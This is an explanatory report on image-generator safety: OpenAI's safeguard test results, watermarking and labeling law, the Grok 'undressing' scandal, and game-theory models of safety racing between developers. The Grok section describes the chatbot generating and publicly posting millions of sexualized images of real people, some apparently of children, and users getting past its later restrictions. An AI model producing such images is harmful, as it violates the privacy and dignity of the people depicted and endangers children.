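OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model that describes the model's risks and the tests the company ran. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks at three points. One program can refuse the prompt before image generation starts, and a second model examines any uploaded pictures and then the finished image before the user sees it.

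OpenAI tested the system with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. It ran them once in the standard mode and more than twice in the slower "thinking" mode, in which the system plans before it draws. Another AI program judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus of those judgments.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
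| Broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the checks | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. But the checks missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures it did produce, so about 99% of the final results were safe in both modes.

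These prompts were much worse than ordinary requests, so the overall rate of harmful pictures should be far lower than 1%. But a determined person can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 60% of the time. OpenAI can reduce that risk by suspending accounts that keep trying.

The company also tested whether the model could make pictures, such as infographics, that would help a novice make dangerous substances, a danger that hardly arose with earlier image models. A bioweapons expert found that a few were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, and kept them for Images 2.5, although that model scored below the threshold.

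OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that forbidden pictures reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with one version and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had reported a lower figure for Images 2.0 in April, 0.9%, so results from different cards aren't directly comparable.

The protection depends heavily on blocking. When the prompts asked for sexual content, the better of the two versions produced a harmless picture only 10.4% of the time. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts, and 0.52% got through.

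OpenAI ran these tests itself, and neither card gives an overall rate for harmless requests blocked by mistake. That rate would show how far the company has achieved what Jang described, and would help show whether the looser rules are also more precise.

### How provenance marks work

A provenance mark shows that an image was made by AI, and developers use two main kinds. One is a signed record that follows a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The generator's software records which program made the picture and computes a hash, a short code that depends on the picture's exact data. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature and compute the hash again, and the two hashes won't match if someone has altered the picture.

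The record is stored in the file alongside the picture, so it is easily lost. A screenshot does not copy it, and resizing, converting or uploading the file can remove it, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges.

SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023, puts a watermark in an image's pixels. After an image is generated, a neural network changes it very slightly, in a pattern people can't see. A second network checks for the pattern and produces a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match.

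In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners on 10,000 images with 30 kinds of edit, including color changes, added noise and combinations of edits. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000 under the harshest edits.

| | Edits of random strength | Harshest edits |
|---|---|---|
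| SynthID | 99.98% detected | 99.72% detected |
| Best competing watermark | 90.62% detected | 83.37% detected |

In Google's own tests, the mark survived ordinary edits very well, but these were not attempts by an expert to remove it. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make such attacks difficult and expensive. Even one false alarm in 1,000 is a lot for a large website, which could wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked photographs it checked.

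Combining watermarks with signed records helps, because a watermark can survive a screenshot and a signed record carries more information. But the combination doesn't always show where a picture came from. Microsoft researchers modeled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes for finding a matching picture in a database), and only 20 gave high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

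### Why rivals share a watermark

OpenAI began adding C2PA records to DALL-E 3's pictures in 2024. In April 2026 it announced an invisible watermark for Images 2.0 without naming the technology, and in May it adopted SynthID, which is made by Google, its closest competitor in image generation. ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia also use SynthID or plan to, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. By then Google had used SynthID to mark more than 100 billion images and videos.

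Competition can discourage developers from marking images as AI-generated. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that customers often want pictures with no sign of AI. They examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible labels for deepfakes in only 8%. Gowal and colleagues write that competition over quality can make watermarking "an afterthought", so a watermark must not visibly change the picture.

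SynthID largely avoids this conflict because most users never notice it. It also becomes more useful when companies share it, since a website can check for one mark instead of a different one from each company. Visible labels offer fewer of these advantages, which may be why they were so much rarer. Rivals were more willing to share a safeguard that had little downside for them than one that made their pictures less attractive. A European legal deadline was also only months away when OpenAI adopted SynthID.

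The marks help the public only if someone checks them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 audit in which the publication posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content, with inconsistent results. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* gives one reason. Instagram recognized some pictures from Meta's generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they didn't read the part of the file where Meta puts its mark.

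OpenAI and Google let people check pictures for marks that show they were made with AI. A negative result proves little, though. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that the company's tool may miss an AI-made picture if someone removed the marks or another company's model made it.

### What labeling laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. The marks must be effective, reliable and hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in the course of their work must also disclose it visibly, with looser rules for art and satire. The marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for older ones, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or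 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

A voluntary code explains how to comply with the law. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) reports that providers who sign must use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as a signed record and a watermark, and offer a way to detect them. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs have signed, but xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories on November 18. The law still applies to them, but they must show compliance another way.

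The law reduces the commercial risk of marking images, because competitors can't legally sell unmarked ones in Europe either. Google signed the EU's transparency code with reservations. Massin (2026) warns in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that too many overlapping labels could confuse people. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) criticizes Article 50 for not requiring independent tests of whether a company's marks work.

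China has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025, so many of the largest developers now face such rules in at least one major market. Open models remain the main gap. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Article 50 covers finished systems, such as an app or website, even when they are open source, but not the underlying model alone. A developer can therefore publish weights without a watermark, and a person who runs them at home for private use does not have to add one.

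## What happened when Grok was used to undress people in photos?

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to alter photos of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. In eleven days Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualized images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, had loosened its rules on sexual material while trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so competition was probably one cause. But rivals under similar pressure kept stricter limits, and former employees say management ignored repeated warnings.

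### Looser rules during 2025

The most detailed account of xAI's decisions is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from February 2, 2026. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous.

In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual material. The company had told several teams to skip such material, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it. By summer that rule had changed, according to two people. One of them, who worked on the image generator, often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

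In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy" mode, intended mostly for sexual content, according to TechSpot. A press release cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) promoted the mode as expanding creative freedom in AI video.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's filters were poorly suited to this problem because they found child sexual abuse material mainly by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, which a newly altered photograph wouldn't match. The public also had warning, since a June 2025 post about Grok altering photos of women got more than 27 million views.

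For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size doesn't show how many people worked on sexual images. A small group of senior leaders was also responsible for safety, but three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

### The surge and the restrictions

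That same month, xAI built its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

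xAI said nothing at first. News reports quoted an apology from Grok for a sexualized image of two young girls, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it. Another post from Grok's account, quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. X's own statement put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who had Grok make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the site's history, without mentioning the images.

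On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but critics said X was now charging for the abuse. The next restriction came on January 14, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X said its Grok account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user, including those who paid. It also announced a block on such pictures where they are illegal, which xAI would also apply to the separate Grok app.

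These restrictions had gaps. Grok's account did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make bikini pictures of real people in the app. In February, Reuters journalists got Grok to make sexualized images even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026).

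In June, WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still online on the Grok platform, and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI had therefore not cleaned up its site five months after promising to act, though the finding doesn't show when users made the pictures.

### Counts and estimates

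Nobody has examined every image that Grok posted. The figures in the millions, and the figure of 23,000 images of children, are estimates extrapolated from a smaller set of images.

| Figure | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 311,762 | Images Grok posted in the nine days before December 31 | Count |
| More than 4.4 million | Images Grok posted from December 31 to January 8 | Count |
| 12,995 | Sexualized images in a sample of 20,000 | Count within the sample |
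| 101 | Sexualized images in that sample that appeared to show children | Count within the sample |
| 1.8 million | Sexualized images of women, over nine days | Estimate |
| 3.0 million | Sexualized images of anyone, over eleven days | Estimate |
| 23,338 | Sexualized images that appeared to show children, over eleven days | Estimate |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew the sample of 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million that Grok made between December 29 and January 8, and classified them with the help of AI. Musk had sued the center, a British nonprofit, in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending in January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the center's results.

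Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images in the total. Multiplying 12,995 by 231 gives the 3 million, and multiplying 101 by 231 gives about 23,300. The second figure is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Another random sample of the same size might well have contained 85 or 115 such images, and the 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For all sexualized images, the sampling error is only about 1% in either direction.

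Classification is a bigger source of uncertainty. The center counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition doesn't depend on consent, so it includes bikini pictures that adults requested of themselves. The age estimates also rely on appearance. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

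The New York Times reached its lower figure separately, using two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January and checking some of the results by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women. This estimate leaves out men and children and covers two fewer days than the higher one, which explains part of the gap.

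A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), looked at more than 20,000 of Grok's images. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% is higher than the center's 0.5% at least partly because it includes 18-year-olds and pictures that weren't sexual.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even by the lowest estimate, Grok posted about 40 times as many sexualized images in nine days. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a video takes more work to make than a picture.

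### Was competition the cause?

Siddiqui and colleagues describe xAI as desperate for users. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps, which bothered Musk. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI released flirtatious AI companions and instructed them to keep users chatting. Former employees saw the sexual material as part of the same push for popularity.

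Grok did become more popular. It entered the top ten free iPhone apps, and its average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than over the same dates in December. Musk boasted about the app rankings and heavy usage. The increase shows that the scandal didn't drive users away at first, but it doesn't show that xAI planned the scandal. Musk was also promoting a new Grok model, and worldwide news coverage would have attracted some people who had no interest in sexual images.

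French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. That would be a different motive from taking customers away from ChatGPT.

Musk's preferences are another explanation. He had presented Grok from the start as an edgy alternative to chatbots he considered "woke", and X had long allowed adult content, so xAI might have had loose rules even without a strong competitor. But being edgy was also a way to stand out in a crowded market, so this explanation overlaps with competition.

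Haste explains little here, although competition often does harm by making companies rush. Warnings had been coming for months, and the number of images fell sharply as soon as X limited the feature to paying users. X could presumably have launched the feature with that limit, or with the later ban on revealing clothing. The company seems more likely to have accepted a known risk than to have missed it in a rush.

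xAI, X and Musk didn't respond to the Washington Post's questions. In public, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixes the problem when someone manipulates it into doing something unexpected. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity.

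Musk's first statement doesn't contradict the center's estimate, because the estimate includes images of children in underwear or swimwear. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Manipulation is also a poor explanation for millions of images, because many users got them just by asking.

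### Why rivals didn't do the same

OpenAI and Google were competing for the same users, and OpenAI had declared its "code red" only weeks earlier, but neither released anything comparable. The largest AI companies have usually set strict limits on sexual images and on altering pictures of real people, and they had far more staff than xAI to enforce them.

OpenAI and Google also had more to lose. ChatGPT had far more users than Grok, and Google depends on advertisers who don't want to appear next to abuse. A scandal like this could have hurt either company much more than the extra downloads helped. xAI was far behind, so it had more to gain from attention and fewer customers to offend. This probably explains part of the difference, although other companies that were behind, such as Microsoft, didn't take the same risk.

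Grok also differed as a product, because it posted its pictures publicly on a social network, where other users could see what the tool could do. ChatGPT users have to share their pictures themselves. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. But owning a social network didn't make the outcome inevitable, since Meta owns large ones and also makes an image generator.

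David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told the Washington Post that companies across the industry are loosening their limits on realistic images of real people as they try to show that their user numbers are growing. OpenAI, for example, has loosened its rules on public figures, but in its own tests it still blocked most attempts to make sexual images. Competition may push many companies in the same direction, but xAI chose to go much further than the others.

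After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building systems to detect abuse and protect children.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, 2026 into X, the site where the pictures spread. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked. On February 3, Ofcom found that xAI, the company that built the image generator, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Britain's data protection regulator has opened a separate investigation.

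On October 14, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some users without a verified age had been able to see pornography on X. The company fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case, which had little to do with Grok. Sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent are illegal content, so they remain part of the investigation. Ofcom has announced no findings about them and promised another update before the end of the year.

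The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. One issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. More than ten months later, the Commission has not reached a decision. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or should first enforce the ones it has.

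French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation, but the federal government largely did not intervene, according to *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026).

In July, the British member of parliament Jess Asato sued xAI over fake sexualized images that users had made of her after she criticized Musk and Grok. She accuses xAI of misusing private information and breaking data protection law, and wants a court to order permanent technical measures against such images. Her lawyers say this is the first case to apply privacy law directly to an AI developer. They also say Grok's instructions forbid helping with crimes but place no limits on fictional sexual content for adults, even if it is dark or violent.

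According to Vergnolle, other plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out industry-standard safeguards. Courts have yet to test these allegations.

### Bans on the tools themselves

On December 2, 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes what negotiators agreed in May. Companies may not sell an AI system made to produce this material, or any AI system without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so. The second rule matters more for Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

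The ban covers realistic fakes, including video and audio, that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict that person in explicit sexual activity, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. A fake picture of an adult in a bikini doesn't clearly fit that description, so many of the January images might have been legal under the ban.

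The American Take It Down Act, from May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the person pictured usually has to find the image first, and the law doesn't require developers to stop their generators from making such images. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

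Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the EU ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only one that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million from the EU. One day is too short to judge a ban. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading through their services.

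## Why would competing developers spend less on safety?

Competing developers have a reason to skip precautions that cost them sales, especially if other people suffer most of the harm. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps show when this happens and what could prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from models with assumed numbers, and a recent experiment with human players confirmed neither of its main hypotheses.

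### Two companies and one decision

Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar image generators in a market worth $100 million. Each can either spend $10 million on extra tests, which delay its launch, or skip them. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one skips the tests, it launches first and takes $70 million of the sales. A company that skips the tests also expects to lose $15 million through lawsuits, refunds and a worse reputation. The table shows what each company has left, in millions of dollars.

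| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 20, B gets 55 |
| A skips the tests | A gets 55, B gets 20 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If B tests, A gets $55 million by skipping the tests and $40 million by doing them. If B skips, A gets $35 million by skipping and $20 million by testing. Either way, A gets $15 million more by skipping, and B is in the same position. So both skip and get $35 million each, although they would have had $40 million each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misjudged the danger, and the tests would pay for themselves, since they cost $10 million and prevent a loss of $15 million. The companies skip them because a company that launches later than its competitor could lose $20 million in sales.

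Now suppose courts make developers pay for more of the harm, so a company that skips the tests expects to lose $40 million instead of $15 million.

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 20, B gets 30 |
| A skips the tests | A gets 30, B gets 20 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Testing is now worth $10 million more to each company, whatever the other does. The turning point is an expected loss of $30 million, which equals the $20 million in extra sales plus the $10 million saved on tests. Customers could also reverse the original result. If they cared enough about safety that an early launch won less than $5 million in extra sales, both companies would test.

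In most industries, market forces, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to make their products safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that these incentives appear to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm from an unsafe product also falls on people who aren't customers. For example, the possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners.

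If skipping the tests did $100 million of harm in total, the company in the first table would pay for only 15% of it. The other $85 million isn't in the table, so it doesn't affect a company that cares only about profit. The company would start testing if it had to pay for more than 30% of the harm.

### When the winner takes everything

In that example, the slower company still gets 30% of the market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with only one winner, the team that builds the first powerful AI.

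Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. A weaker team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.8 and wins. The risk of disaster is then 60%, compared with 10% if the stronger team had won.

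A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equal teams, that happens 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

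s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a maximum capability of 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
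| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win without taking chances, so it has less to lose by taking them. Greater hostility between teams also raises the risk because it makes losing feel worse.

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety more than a team that doesn't know, because it will probably lose otherwise. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, but its precautions depend on its lead over the second-strongest. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take full precautions.

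There are exceptions. Teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own if enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

Secrecy about progress also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other, an effect the formulas leave out. In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, summarized in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. Not knowing each other's progress may therefore reduce the danger when rivals have no agreement, but make an agreement harder to keep.

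### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many steps and income along the way. Developers choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whoever earns more. Unsafe work is s times as fast (s here means speed, not safety), but with probability p it leads to a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings.

When the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep their earnings only if they avoid a setback, which has probability p. Both developers are better off if both are safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the risk of a setback must be above 33% to meet this condition.

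The second comparison shows which behavior spreads. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. After accounting for speed (s) and setback risk (p), safe work spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, which requires a setback risk above 78%.

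| Risk of a setback | What developers choose | What would earn them more | Effect of requiring safe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

Regulation helps in a wider range of conditions when more than two developers compete, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

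In the table, "harmful" means harmful to the developers' own average earnings, which Han and colleagues use to measure welfare. If unsafe work also hurts people outside the race, requiring safe work could be worthwhile even when the risk of a setback is below 33%.

Monitoring becomes the main influence on the results if the prize is so distant that regular income matters more. Suppose that the risk of a setback is 60% and that an unsafe developer has a 10% chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's income. With the model's standard values, a developer that is always safe earns an average of 0.92 per round against one safe and one unsafe rival, while one that is always unsafe earns 0.83. Without monitoring, the safe developer would earn 0.80 and the unsafe one 0.88.

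In this slower race, safe work may also spread when setbacks are unlikely, even though every developer would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging speed in that case, but their advice again doesn't account for harm to outsiders.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Gan examines two reasons for AI labs to race. One is the contest to become the commercial leader, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. The other, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, but each lab considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

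The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. In the main version of the model, slower progress lowers the total danger because it leaves more time to learn about safety before each advance.

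Gan then works out how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it:

required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the loss from waiting one month, set at 0.25%. κ, set at 0.075, measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's chance of winning. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. π, set at one half, is the prize's share of the labs' total value.

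With three labs, each lab loses 0.25% by waiting but counts only a third of the danger, so waiting must reduce the danger by three times as much, or 0.75%, to be worthwhile. Each lab also loses ground to its competitors by waiting, which adds 7.5% to the required reduction, for a total of about 8.3%. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because no lab would lose ground and the labs together would count all of the danger.

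| | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

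None of these numbers is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The model produced the other rows, such as the 69 months and 6% under a common rule. That rule nearly stops research, and the labs finish only because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

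If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. Labs would not choose the assumed pace, however strong the contest, if the starting risk is below about 12% or the race takes less than about 13 months.

The two forces multiply each other, so it is hard to say which matters more. Three labs that ignore part of the danger but have no contest to win face a 12% risk. If they have a contest but count all of the danger from their own research, the risk is 33%. With both forces, it is 75%. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after labs already count all of the danger closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

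### Restraint, audits and open publication

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone doesn't reduce the risk much. If one of the three labs adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

Safety audits don't slow the race either, unless they come with a limit on speed. Gan concludes this about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

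Those racing labs would have no computing power left for customers, which few real companies could sustain for long. The model allows this because the labs' payoff leaves out income from customers, so Gan may overstate how much labs would speed up in response to audits. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work.

The most surprising result is that all labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward, so the lab would face the full danger its research added.

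Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk usually rises when teams know how strong their rivals are, but in their model this information doesn't show teams how to catch up. In Gan's model, by contrast, the labs share the knowledge needed to catch up, so no lab can have a lead.

Real publication falls short of this ideal because labs can publish late to keep a head start, or hold back some of their research. Foreign competitors can also use whatever domestic labs publish. The danger in Gan's model is that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so the result has little bearing on people who misuse published work. With image generators, misuse is the main concern, and published models can't be recalled.

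### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race for money. The players acted as companies and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

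The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a winner could lose all their points from the race, and unsafe choices made that more likely. For a winner who had chosen unsafe development every time, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race didn't face this risk.

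A player's best choice could depend on what the rival did. In the 60% group, a player whose rival was always safe could expect 59 points by always being safe and 49 by always being unsafe. Against a rival who was always unsafe, the player could expect 5 points by being safe and 27 by being unsafe.

The main analysis covered 338 participants, who chose unsafe development 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected fewer unsafe choices in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but the rate was 56% in both. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't. The 10% group, which they added later, chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

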